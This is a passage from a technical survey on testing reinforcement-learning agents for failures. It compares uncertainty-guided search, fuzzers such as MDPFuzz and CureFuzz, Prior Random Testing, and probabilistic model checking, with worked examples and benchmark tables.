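Uncertainty scores are hard to interpret once an agent is certain to fail. Suppose the parking agent is sliding into a parked car and all four actions have a value of −100. The gap between the two best actions is zero, and a softmax over the values gives the maximum entropy of 1.39, so both scores indicate maximum uncertainty. But if five value networks all predict −100 for every action, their disagreement is zero, which indicates minimum uncertainty.

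Neither result helps the tester find the mistake, which happened earlier. A search that favours small gaps may even concentrate on states where nothing can be done. If a configuration starts in such a state, the failure says nothing about the agent's ability, because no other policy could have avoided it. (An importance ranking, which orders states by how much the choice of action matters, gives these states a low rank.)

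*Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide when a robot should act if it has only one attempt at hitting a puck into a goal outside its reach. The robot first pokes the puck so that an ensemble of networks can estimate physical properties such as friction and measure how uncertain the estimates are. It strikes only when the uncertainty about each property falls below a threshold derived from successful trials. The robot succeeded in 90% of attempts after exploring for less than 1.2 seconds on average, while the alternatives either reached at most 40% or needed extra simulation and retraining. The improvement comes from the whole method, including the learned way of poking, so the effect of the uncertainty threshold alone is unknown.

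### Sure and safe

In the best case, the agent has had plenty of relevant training and one action is clearly better than the others. In most of the drone flights, the agent was certain and flew safely. An uncertainty-guided search saves simulator runs by skipping such episodes.

Configurations where the agent is confident can still contain many failures because there are so many of them. Suppose the agent is confident in 95% of configurations, and fails in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 configurations, 95 are confident failures and 50 are uncertain ones. Testing only the uncertain configurations would find failures at ten times the rate of testing the confident ones, but it would miss about two thirds of all failures.

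A policy's confident success may also depend on conditions staying the same. For example, a robot that has memorised where to put a bowl looks reliable as long as the plate stays in its usual place. The policy in Lee and Har's main experiments succeeded in 95.4% of runs on a standard set of long tasks, but in 11.0% after they moved the objects.

### The case for better scores

Defenders of uncertainty scores can reply that many failures seem confident only because confidence was measured the wrong way. KataGo's predicted probability of winning does not show how much relevant experience the prediction rests on, so epistemic uncertainty could be high even when that probability is 99%. Lee and Har's results support this reply. Scores from changing the model's weights ranked failures better than scores from sampling the unchanged model's actions in all 12 sets of tasks, with an average AUROC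 of 0.87 compared with 0.81.

KataGo's training after the attack also suggests that the failure came from a lack of data. Its developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already in progress. The opponent's success fell steadily, until it won none of 50 games against a newer version of KataGo that used a small amount of search. If so little extra data could fix the problem, a good measure of unfamiliarity might have given these positions a high score before the attack was known.

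This is the strongest reply, but nobody has shown that such a score would have found the weakness. Wang and colleagues did not apply random network distillation or an ensemble to the losing positions. The extra data also had not made KataGo safe against variations of the attack. After further training, their opponent used a slightly different form of it to win 47% of 400 games against the newer version with 4,096 search steps per move. The reply also does not address mistaken rewards, because the agent has ample experience of the behaviour that the tester considers a failure.

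An uncertainty score can be useful without finding every failure. Random tests can still catch some failures where the agent is confident, and the score only has to make the other runs find more failures than the same number of random runs would.

### From monitoring an episode to choosing a test

Predicting failure during an episode is easier than choosing tests beforehand, because the monitor can use what has already happened. One second before a car leaves the road, for example, the camera image may already show that something is wrong. Lee and Har's method raised its alarms after 56% of the run on average, and FIPER after about 30%. A tester who waits that long has already used much of the simulator time that the score was meant to save.

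Before the run, the tester has only the configuration and the agent's first observation. Römer and colleagues note that their scores vary considerably during a run and are often lowest at the first step. Low scores are a problem only if they put the configurations in the wrong order, which could happen if the start contains little information about the outcome.

Some monitoring results also depend on information that becomes available only during the episode. Römer and colleagues found that adding up uncertainty over a whole run identified failures mainly because failed runs lasted longer. Lee and Har used the highest score in each run, which also gives longer runs more chances to reach a high value. Darabi and colleagues' method ranked failures almost perfectly, but its score includes how close the agent was to the goal at the end of the episode. They define success as getting within 1 m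 of the goal, so the score comes close to measuring the outcome.

Many uncertain flights are safe, which is another reason for caution in using uncertainty to predict failure. Khatiri and colleagues built a monitor that detects unusual changes in the drone's heading. It identified uncertain flights with 90–96% precision and 84–93% recall. For unsafe flights, it had 43% precision and 52% recall in the varied layouts, and 74% precision and 87% recall in the dangerous ones. Even a perfect detector of uncertainty could not have had much higher precision for unsafe flights, because only 50% of the uncertain flights in the varied layouts and 74% in the dangerous ones were unsafe.

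Those tests contained far more failures than a tester would expect from a well-trained agent. In the dangerous layouts, 25% of flights were unsafe, and the monitor raised false alarms in 10% of the safe ones. Suppose a score worked equally well for an agent that fails in 1.4% of configurations. Among 10,000 configurations, it would select about 122 of the 140 failures, along with about 1,025 configurations that pass. About 11% of the selected configurations would be failures, compared with 74% of the flights the monitor flagged. This is still almost eight times the rate from random selection, but it assumes that the tester could get the score without first running the episode.

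Testing is easier than monitoring in one respect, because a wrongly selected test wastes only one simulator run, while a monitor's false alarm may stop a robot that was working safely. The tester also doesn't need a threshold, only a ranking in which failures are more common near the top. A precision of 43% would mean frequent interruptions for a drone pilot but an excellent hit rate in a search.

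The agents and conditions also differ. The driving and robot-arm studies used policies trained by imitation, and the drones used conventional obstacle avoidance. Researchers often caused the failures by changing the weather, the objects or their positions. If a tester draws configurations from the same generator used to train the agent, they may differ much less in familiarity, which would make uncertainty a weaker signal. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes choosing tests by task difficulty and by distance from tests that have already passed. A tester can use both criteria before a run without measuring the agent's uncertainty, so they still work if the agent is confidently wrong.

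## Comparison with fuzzing

Ranking by uncertainty draws fresh configurations from the random generator, whereas a fuzzer makes new tests by altering old ones, which it chooses partly based on earlier results. Software testers have long used fuzzing to make programs crash, and several research groups have adapted it to trained agents.

### The fuzzer's loop

A typical fuzzer for agents works in five steps:

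1. **Seed pool.** It runs a number of random configurations and stores them as seeds, together with their results.
2. **Selection.** It picks a seed, usually with a higher probability for seeds that look promising.
3. **Mutation.** It makes a small random change to the seed, for example by turning the parking agent's initial heading by two degrees.
4. **Execution.** It runs the agent from the new configuration.
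5. **Retention.** If the run fails, the fuzzer records the failure. If the run passes, the fuzzer either adds the configuration to the pool or discards it.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the testing budget runs out.

The agent's uncertainty could influence three of these steps. In selection, the fuzzer could favour seeds on which the agent was unsure. It has already run every seed, so it can score the whole episode without more simulator runs, which avoids the main practical difficulty of ranking fresh candidates. In mutation, the fuzzer could generate twenty variants of a seed, score the first state of each and run only the most uncertain one, although a first state often contains little information about the outcome. In retention, the fuzzer could keep a passing test if the agent was less sure in it than in the seed it came from. Over many rounds, this would move the search towards episodes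 in which the agent is very unsure, even if no test had failed yet.

### MDPFuzz

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presents a fuzzer that uses only the sequence of states and total reward from each run, so it needs no access to the agent's network. It spends two hours filling a pool with random configurations and then fuzzes for 12 hours.

MDPFuzz selects seeds by their sensitivity. It changes the seed x by a small random amount Δ, runs the agent again and compares the total rewards r:

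E(x) = |r(x) − r(x + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖

MDPFuzz selects a seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity, E(x). Suppose a two-degree change in heading lowers the parking agent's reward from −20 to −50 for one seed and from −40 to −42 for another. Their sensitivities are 15 and 1 per degree, so MDPFuzz is 15 times as likely to pick the first seed, even though the agent originally did better on it.

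Sensitivity is related to agent uncertainty. If the agent is nearly undecided between two actions, a small change in the starting state can flip its choice, and the reward may change a lot. If both actions are equally good, though, the reward hardly changes and sensitivity stays low. Sensitivity therefore gives little weight to the harmless indecision that raises entropy and lowers the action margin. But to measure it, MDPFuzz has to run the agent a second time for every seed in the pool.

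A passing test enters the pool if its reward is lower than that of its parent seed, or if its sequence of states is unusual. MDPFuzz measures how usual a sequence s₀, s₁, …, s_M is by its estimated probability density:

p(s₀) · Πₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

This formula relies on the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. MDPFuzz therefore needs only two density models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of ten normal distributions. The fuzzer keeps a test if its density is below 0.01 and then updates the models. In an example from Pang and colleagues' article, the density of a new sequence rises from 0.008 to 0.048 after the update, so similar sequences no longer count as unusual.

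This rule is called coverage guidance, by analogy with fuzzers that try to reach every part of a program's code. A low density means the tester has seen few similar sequences. The density does not depend on what the agent encountered in training, and passes and failures affect the density models in the same way.

Pang and colleagues tested five systems, including two that drive cars in the CARLA simulator, and found 598 failures. On BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot, 129 of 6,695 mutated configurations (1.9%) failed. They also ran MDPFuzz without coverage guidance, found fewer failures, and concluded that coverage made the search more efficient. They did not include random testing as a baseline.

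### The replication

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion about coverage. They first examined the original code and found several faults:

- In a game where three agents must avoid each other, the code stored references to the initial states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the pool filled up with final states, and mutating those probably led to very short runs.
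- In the same game, the code computed perturbed configurations for the sensitivity score but then did not use them.
- On BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.
- The version without coverage existed only for BipedalWalker, and even there it still computed the densities without using them, which slowed it down.

The code also departed from the published algorithm. For example, it capped each ratio in the density formula at 1 and updated one of the two density models with only the first state of each sequence. Pang and colleagues told the replicators that using fewer states was a compromise between efficiency and accuracy.

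Mazouni and colleagues repaired the code and repeated the experiment on the four original tasks. On all but CARLA, the fuzzer without coverage guidance found more failures than full MDPFuzz and ran the same number of tests in less than half the time. On the three-agent game, the faulty code reproduced the original result and the repaired code reversed it, which suggests that the faults were present in the original evaluation.

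Speed alone could explain that outcome. Mazouni and colleagues therefore reimplemented both versions and compared them on seven tasks with a fixed budget of 5,000 tests, so that the time spent computing coverage no longer mattered. The version without coverage still found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the density models, but none justified using the models.

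Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On Lunar Lander, they found no more failures than random testing did. The agent failed there in only about 0.5% of configurations, the lowest rate of any task. Mazouni and colleagues mapped these failures with four million evenly spaced tests and found dense clusters, which should have helped a search that mutates promising seeds. One task is not enough to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that fuzzing works best where failures are rarest.

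### CureFuzz

CureFuzz, the method in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the density models with random network distillation, in which a predictor learns to reproduce a random target network's output for the current state. CureFuzz averages the predictor's error over all states in an episode and treats a high average as a sign of novelty. The paper's introduction describes this score as an error in predicting the next states, but the algorithm does not predict next states.

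CureFuzz trains this predictor only on states from its own tests, not on the agent's training data. In the pseudocode, it does not even train on the random runs that fill the initial pool. A high prediction error therefore marks states that are new to the fuzzer, so the score is closer to the fuzzer's uncertainty than to the agent's.

CureFuzz combines novelty with two other scores to select seeds:

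E(x) = exp(−αr) + exp(βi) + γd

Here r is the total reward, i is the novelty score, and d is the distance between the final states of the original run and a run from a slightly altered start. The factors α, β and γ set the weights. The reward term can become very small for a good agent. If total rewards are around 300 and α is 0.01, it is about 0.05, while the novelty term is always at least 1. Selection then depends mainly on novelty and on how much a small change to the start alters the final state. CureFuzz keeps a passing test if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's.

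In the CureFuzz article's experiments, CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz on all five systems. On BipedalWalker, it found 658 in 12 hours, while MDPFuzz found 126. CureFuzz was also much faster. The article lists computing times of 0.011 seconds for CureFuzz and 0.970 seconds for MDPFuzz on that task, apparently for analysing one test. The improvement could therefore have come from better guidance, from avoiding the slow density models, or from both.

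### The 2026 benchmark

A benchmark published in July 2026 by Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on the same agents. In addition to MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, it included three other methods:

- G-Model generates configurations with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs.
- QDFuzz searches for failures with different kinds of behaviour, using a family of algorithms called quality diversity.

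Each method had 12 hours per environment, and Kang and colleagues repeated every experiment five times. The table shows the average number of distinct, valid failures, with the hit rate in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
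| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, though its lead over random testing on MountainCar was only 2%. On CARLA, its results varied a lot across the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 160 failures. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks.

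In the CureFuzz article, CureFuzz found five times as many failures as MDPFuzz on BipedalWalker, but in this benchmark MDPFuzz found 12 times as many as CureFuzz. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues used what they call the updated version of MDPFuzz, citing the replication. This version probably does not compute coverage. It ran 81% as many tests on BipedalWalker as random testing did, while in the replication coverage more than doubled the running time on that task. Kang and colleagues also describe its guidance as driven by sensitivity. If it does not compute coverage, the most successful fuzzer in the benchmark uses only reward and sensitivity.

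### Speed and guidance

The number of failures a method finds is the number of tests it runs multiplied by its hit rate. Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed helps explain why it beat the slower fuzzers, but not why it beat random testing, which ran more tests in all three environments. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests and MDPFuzz about 359,000, but MDPFuzz found 49% more failures because its hit rate was 1.8 times as high.

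How well QDFuzz compares with other methods depends heavily on the speed of the simulator. It had the highest hit rate on BipedalWalker, three times that of random testing, but it ran only about 132,000 tests and found slightly fewer failures. A random test took about 0.1 seconds there, so any extra computation greatly reduced the number of tests. If each simulator run took 30 seconds and the hit rates stayed the same, QDFuzz would find far more failures than random testing in the same amount of time.

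CARLA is closer to that situation, since a random test took about 18 seconds. All six methods ran between 1,900 and 2,400 tests, so differences in the number of failures mostly reflect how well each method chose its tests. CureFuzz ran 7% fewer tests than random testing on CARLA and had almost the same hit rate. On MountainCar, its hit rate was a third higher than random testing's, but it ran only 14% as many tests. On BipedalWalker, it ran fewer tests and had a lower hit rate. Its guidance, including the novelty score, therefore raised the hit rate on only one of the three tasks.

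### Did CureFuzz reach a limit?

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures on BipedalWalker in all five repetitions, even though the number of tests it ran varied by 2.5%. Kang and colleagues had given each fuzzer 1,000 initial seeds for that task, and the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

One explanation is that CureFuzz's code removes a seed from the pool once it has led to a failure, so the search would stop after one failure per seed. Kang and colleagues do not mention such a rule, but they report that CureFuzz prunes its seeds aggressively and ended its BipedalWalker search within eight hours. The published algorithm only adds seeds and runs until time is up, so the pruning presumably comes from the code.

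Another experiment in the benchmark also points to a limit, because the number of failures CureFuzz found hardly changed when the agent's failure rate changed a lot. Kang and colleagues trained six new versions of the BipedalWalker agent, each using failures found by a different method, and tested all six with every method. Random testing found between 3,629 and 6,502 failures, depending on the agent. CureFuzz found 804 before the retraining and between 785 and 804 after it.

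Results from the other environments fit a limit of one failure per initial seed less closely. On CARLA, CureFuzz found 140 failures from 100 initial seeds, which is possible only if seeds added later can also lead to failures. On MountainCar, it found 1,045 failures from 10,000 seeds and stopped within four hours, so it must have dropped most seeds without finding a failure from them.

If there was a limit on BipedalWalker, CureFuzz might have found more than 1,000 failures in 12 hours without it. Its measured hit rate may also be too low, because a fuzzer that drops its most productive seeds spends more and more of its tests on less productive ones. Even so, random testing at its own average hit rate would have found about 1,580 failures in the 87,379 tests that CureFuzz ran.

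### Variety of failures

CureFuzz is designed to find many, varied failures. Kang and colleagues measured variety by clustering the failing configurations and, separately, the agent's behaviour in those failures. On CARLA, CureFuzz's failing configurations formed 12 clusters on average, compared with four for MDPFuzz and two for random testing. The agent's behaviour formed 7.4 clusters with CureFuzz, 2.0 with MDPFuzz and 6.2 with random testing, but CureFuzz's result varied so much between repetitions that its lead over random testing means little. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz's failures covered only two clusters of behaviour, while those from random testing covered about 16.

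The 12 clusters may also exaggerate the difference. Random configurations are spread over the whole space, so they may not form separate groups. Mutating 100 seeds produces 100 small groups of similar configurations, which a clustering algorithm can easily tell apart. The benchmark's clustering method compares numbers of clusters by how well separated the clusters are, which requires at least two. If Kang and colleagues clustered each method's failures separately, a result of two could mean either that the failures were very similar or that they were spread too evenly to form groups.

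The fuzzers found different failures. Kang and colleagues report that hardly any seeds led to failures under more than one method, and they recommend combining fuzzers. A search guided by the agent's uncertainty could therefore be useful even if it found fewer failures than MDPFuzz, provided the other methods missed them.

### Prior Random Testing

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes Prior Random Testing, in which the tester states which value of each setting makes the task hardest. The method then spreads tests evenly over the possible configurations while giving priority to the hardest ones. It uses neither a seed pool nor a learned score.

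The method fills the largest gap left by existing tests, one setting at a time. Suppose a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method first tries a value near 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest test, and then one near 0.5, which is 0.2 away. This favours extreme values, which are often the hardest. For example, large initial speeds and angles are difficult for a pole that starts upright on a cart. If the hardest value is in the middle of the range, as in MountainCar, where the car has to start from the valley floor without momentum, the tester remaps the range so that the method tries the middle first.

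The experimenters compared the method with four others and with random testing, using agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. They repeated each search 20 times. The table shows the average number of tests needed to find the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
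| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on three of the four tasks, although its lead over CureFuzz and quality diversity on the humanoid was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz needed the fewest on MountainCar.

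The rewards help explain MDPFuzz's mixed results. The MountainCar agent loses one point per step and fails if it takes more than 200 steps, so a lower reward means the run came closer to failing. By keeping tests with lower rewards, MDPFuzz moves steadily towards failure. In Cart Pole, every passing run earns exactly 500 points, so a passing test can't have a lower reward than a passing parent, and sensitivity is zero unless the small change in the start makes the agent fail. MDPFuzz therefore gets almost no guidance from rewards in Cart Pole, where it needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing.

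MDPFuzz's result on MountainCar also depends on whether the initial random runs count as tests. The experimenters first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 passing configurations from random runs. They apparently left these runs out of the totals, since they mention counting preparatory runs only for quality diversity. Including them would raise MDPFuzz's total on MountainCar from 96 to about 2,100, close to the total for random testing. On Cart Pole, 2,000 random runs would reveal 4.5 failures on average before either fuzzer started.

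The main limitation of Prior Random Testing is that it relies on the tester's idea of what is difficult. The article cites evidence that an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, which is why the method also spreads its tests out. For a task like parking, with many possible layouts, the hardest configurations may be less obvious.

### What this means for an uncertainty baseline

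None of the six methods in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues uses the agent's uncertainty. CureFuzz comes closest in technique, but it searches for states that are new to the fuzzer, so its weak results are not evidence against a score that measures what the agent has learned. MDPFuzz's good results are not direct evidence for such a score, although the sensitivity it measures should partly overlap with agent uncertainty.

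A good way to test this would be to change the fuzzer without coverage so that it selects seeds by the agent's average action margin instead of by their sensitivity. This would remove the need for a second run of each seed, but it would also favour episodes in which the margin is small because several actions are equally good. Comparing the two versions of the fuzzer would show which effect matters more.

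Agent uncertainty may add the most to fuzzing on tasks like Cart Pole, where all passing runs have the same reward. The agent's margin can still differ between these runs, so a fuzzer could use it to decide which tests to keep. STARLA's search on Cart Pole included a certainty score of this kind, but its experiments did not isolate the score's effect.

Computing the score must also take little time compared with running the simulator. A value ensemble that takes 4 ms per state, as in the video-streaming study by Rotman and colleagues, would add 0.8 seconds to a 200-step episode. In CARLA, where a test takes 18 seconds, that adds about 4%. In MountainCar, where a random test takes 0.07 seconds, the tester could run only about one-thirteenth as many tests in the same time, so the hit rate would have to be 13 times higher to find as many failures. Scoring all the states in one batch would reduce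 the added time, and using the action margin instead would avoid almost all of it.

Prior Random Testing is a demanding comparison for uncertainty-guided search. On Cart Pole, it reduced the average number of tests before the first failure from 492 to 63 without using any information about the agent. An agent is likely to be uncertain in many of the configurations that a person would call difficult, so a search guided by uncertainty might achieve a similar reduction by finding only those. Measuring the agent's uncertainty would be worth the effort only if it also led to failures in configurations that look easy.

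## Comparison with model checking

Fuzzing and uncertainty-guided search both run the agent, so they provide information only about the tests they run. Model checking uses an explicit model of the environment to compute whether a requirement holds, or with what probability. The result covers every episode possible in the model.

### What a model checker needs and what it returns

A probabilistic model checker needs a model of the environment, the trained policy, and a requirement written in a formal language. The model lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state. A requirement might be that the probability of ever reaching a failed state is at most 5%. The checker then reports whether the policy meets the requirement, or computes the exact probability.

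*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a four-state example in PRISM, a common language for such models. State 2 is the goal, and state 3 can represent a failure. Reaching either state ends the episode.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | State 1 (70%) or state 2 (30%) |
| 0 | b | State 1 (40%) or state 3 (60%) |
| 1 | a | State 2 (80%) or state 3 (20%) |

A policy fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if it takes action a in state 0, and with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it takes action b. In a larger model, each state's failure probability is the weighted average of the failure probabilities of the states that can follow it. This gives one equation per state, and the program solves them together.

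The tool COOL-MC connects reinforcement learning with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced it in a paper of the same name. In the 2026 paper, Gross used it to check an agent that plans the maintenance of three bridges. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9. Every year the agent chooses no work, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge, and its budget is renewed every four years.

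COOL-MC starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The full model has 156,579 states, but this policy can reach only 27,856 of them. Storm computed a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails within 20 years under this policy, compared with zero under the best possible policy. The check took 51 seconds.

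Model checking has the greatest advantage over testing when events are very rare. COOL-MC took under a minute to compute that the same policy uses up its budget with a probability of about 1.2 in a million. Random testing would take about 855,000 simulated episodes on average to produce this outcome once.

Gross also changed the policy's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, which raised the failure probability from 3.55% to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy does less maintenance near the end of the planning period, when a later collapse no longer affects its reward. Such behavior comes from the reward, so the agent's uncertainty would not necessarily reveal it.

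### Importance-driven testing

COOL-MC queries the policy in every state it can reach. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, developed importance-driven testing, which uses the model to choose a smaller number of queries. Before the first query, the tester knows nothing about the policy and has to consider every policy the agent could have. A model checker can then compute two estimates for each state s:

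- the optimistic estimate e_opt(s), the highest probability of staying safe from s that any of these policies achieves;
- the pessimistic estimate e_pes(s), the lowest such probability.

The tester also sets a threshold δ, the probability of staying safe that the policy must reach. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if e_pes(s) ≥ δ and as failing if e_opt(s) < δ.
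3. Stop if the two estimates are nearly equal in every state, or if the testing budget has run out.
4. Rank the states by importance.
5. Query the policy in the most important states.
6. Remove from the model all actions that the policy did not choose in those states, and return to step 1.

(In the article's text, the condition for a failing state is e_opt(s) ≤ δ. With δ = 1 this would mark every state as failing, so the strict inequality in the pseudocode must be the right one.)

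The importance ranking in step 4 compares the best and worst actions in a state:

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)]

Here e_opt(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe after action a, assuming the best possible decisions from then on:

e_opt(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) e_opt(s′), summed over all next states s′

In the four-state example, the probability of staying safe from state 0 is 0.86 after action a and 0.32 after action b. The optimistic estimate is therefore 0.86, the pessimistic estimate is 0.32, and the importance of the state is 0.54. State 1 has only one action, so its importance is 0. If δ is 0.8, a single query in state 0 is enough to classify it as safe or failing. If the policy chooses a, both estimates become 0.86 and the state is safe. If it chooses b, both become 0.32 and the state is failing.

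The ranking changes as the tester learns more. Suppose the parking agent is drifting towards a wall. The last position from which it can still brake in time has high importance, because one action avoids the crash and another makes it inevitable. If the policy doesn't brake there, the agent will crash once it reaches that position. Its last chance to avoid the crash is then the position before, which the tester ranks highly in the next round. By repeating this, the tester traces the failing region backwards from the wall.

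### Proof without querying every state

The method removes only actions that the tested policy does not take. The remaining model therefore always allows the tested policy, and the policy's true probability of staying safe lies between the two estimates. Each removal can only raise the pessimistic estimate or lower the optimistic one.

Once the pessimistic estimate for a state reaches δ, the tested policy meets the requirement from that state, whatever it does in the states the tester has not queried. For example, if δ were 0.3 in the four-state model, the tester could mark state 0 as safe without any query, because even action b gives a probability of 0.32. In the worst case, the tester has to query every state. Only one policy is then left, so the two estimates are equal and the method ends.

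### Results of importance-driven testing

Pranger and colleagues first tested agents in a small grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The grid has 49 cells and the agent can face four directions, which gives 196 states. The agent was required to avoid the lava with certainty. For an agent trained from one fixed starting position, their method classified every state using 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. With randomly chosen queries, the same method had to query almost all the states on average.

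A second agent, trained for the same number of steps but from random starting positions, was safe in every state from which safety was possible. This fits the hypothesis that agents fail where they have learned least, but the comparison covers only two agents, and Pranger and colleagues did not measure uncertainty.

The next test involved drone controllers in a model with 25,517 states. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay within the boundaries with at least 95% probability. The table shows the average time to classify all states at different levels of wind noise.

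| Wind noise | Importance ranking | Random queries | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 s | 1,793 s | 6.7-fold |
| 0.25 | 320 s | 2,227 s | 7.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s | 2.0-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s | 2.1-fold |
| 1.0 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s | 1.7-fold |

(The article's main text assigns the times in the first row to a noise level of 0.25.)

The article's main text gives only the times in the first row, and the advantage is much smaller in strong wind. More decisions probably matter when the wind can push the drone off course, so the tester can skip fewer of the ranked states.

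Even random queries produced a complete classification, because both versions use the model. The proof is valid for any order of queries, and a good order only makes the method finish sooner. In the first row, querying the policy took 0.02 of the 269 seconds, while computing the estimates took 74. With queries this fast, it might have been quicker to query all 25,517 states together and compute the estimates once. Pranger and colleagues do not report that comparison. Saving queries is more useful when the network is slow or each query requires a simulator run.

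The model also separates avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. At a wind noise of 0.75, only 15 states were unsafe because of the policy's decisions. Random testing without the model produced 613 failed tests of the same policy. Most of these tests probably either started in states where no policy could meet the requirement or failed by chance, since a state that meets a 95% requirement can still lead to a failure in one run out of 20.

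For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues clustered similar important states and tested 20% of the states in each cluster. They marked the whole cluster as failing if any tested state failed, and as safe otherwise. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the total time from 127 to 86 minutes.

With clustering, the result is no longer a proof. Suppose a cluster has 25 states and the policy fails in one of them. Testing five states at random misses the failure 80% of the time, and the method then marks all 25 states as safe. The method can also make the opposite error, because finding one failing state leads it to mark the other 24 as unsafe when they may be safe.

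### Why no uncertainty baseline?

Pranger and colleagues compared their ranking with random queries and random testing, but not with queries in the states where the agent was most uncertain. For most uncertainty scores, this baseline would save no queries. To compute the entropy or the action margin, the tester has to pass the state through the agent's network, and the output already shows which action the policy chooses. Scoring all 196 grid states would therefore take 196 queries, and the tester would then know the policy's action in every state.

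The importance ranking avoids this problem because it depends only on the model and the answers to earlier queries. Random network distillation would also avoid it, since it measures how unfamiliar a state is without using the policy. A tester with the agent's training data could order the queries by this measure and compare the results fairly with those of the importance ranking.

### Uncertain decisions and important decisions

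Two hypothetical states of the parking agent show how far the two measures can differ. In the first, the car can pass a parked vehicle equally safely on either side, and the policy steers left or right with equal probability. In the second, a wall is straight ahead. Braking would almost certainly prevent a crash, but the policy assigns 99% probability to driving on.

| | Two safe routes | Wall ahead |
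|---|---|---|
| Policy | 50% left, 50% right | 99% drive on, 1% brake |
| Highest probability of staying safe after each action | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.05 and 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Importance | 0 | 0.93 |
| Chance of failure with the best later decisions | 1% | 94% |

Entropy ranks the first state higher, and importance ranks the second higher. A tester with one run left would waste it by following entropy.

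The importance ranking shows where a mistake would have serious consequences, but the tester still needs the query to find out whether the policy makes one. The state in front of the wall would have the same importance of 0.93 if the policy braked 99% of the time. Entropy describes the policy but does not measure consequences.

A tester who has both the model and the action probabilities can combine them directly. The expected loss of safety in a state is the sum over all actions of

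π(a|s) × [e_opt(s) − e_opt(s, a)]

This is 0 for the two safe routes and 0.99 × 0.93 = 0.92 for the wall. Entropy would add nothing to this calculation, so the agent's uncertainty is most useful to a tester who does not have a model.

Importance can also lead the tester to irrelevant states, because it covers the whole state space, including hazards that the agent never approaches from its usual starting positions. Agent uncertainty has the same problem, since the agent may be very unsure in states it never visits. COOL-MC avoids this problem by considering only reachable states.

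### The gap between the estimates

The difference between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates measures the tester's uncertainty about decisions it has not yet sampled. This uncertainty is epistemic, since enough queries reduce it to zero. In the four-state example, the difference for state 0 is 0.54 before the query and 0 afterwards. The policy can still fail by chance after action a, but the estimate of 0.86 already includes this aleatoric uncertainty.

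As long as the model is correct, the two estimates are strict bounds, so the true result lies in the gap between them. By contrast, the uncertainty of a surrogate such as a Gaussian process depends on assumptions about how similar neighbouring configurations are, and the true result can lie outside the predicted range.

Importance-driven testing uses the gap to decide when to stop and the ranking to decide where to query, because the state with the widest gap is not always a good one to query. Suppose the four-state model had an extra starting state with a single action that leads to state 0. Its gap would also be 0.54, but its importance would be 0, and a query there would reveal nothing because the policy has no choice to make.

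### The cost of a model

A proof about a model applies to the real environment only if the model is right. Suppose the chance of failure in state 1 of the small example is really 40%, not 20%. The probability of staying safe after action a is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the tester's conclusion would be false. Gross warns that the transition probabilities in the bridge model are artificial, so the figure of 3.55% does not describe real bridges. The 2022 version of COOL-MC likewise assumes no formal relation between the environment in which the agent trains and the model that the tool checks.

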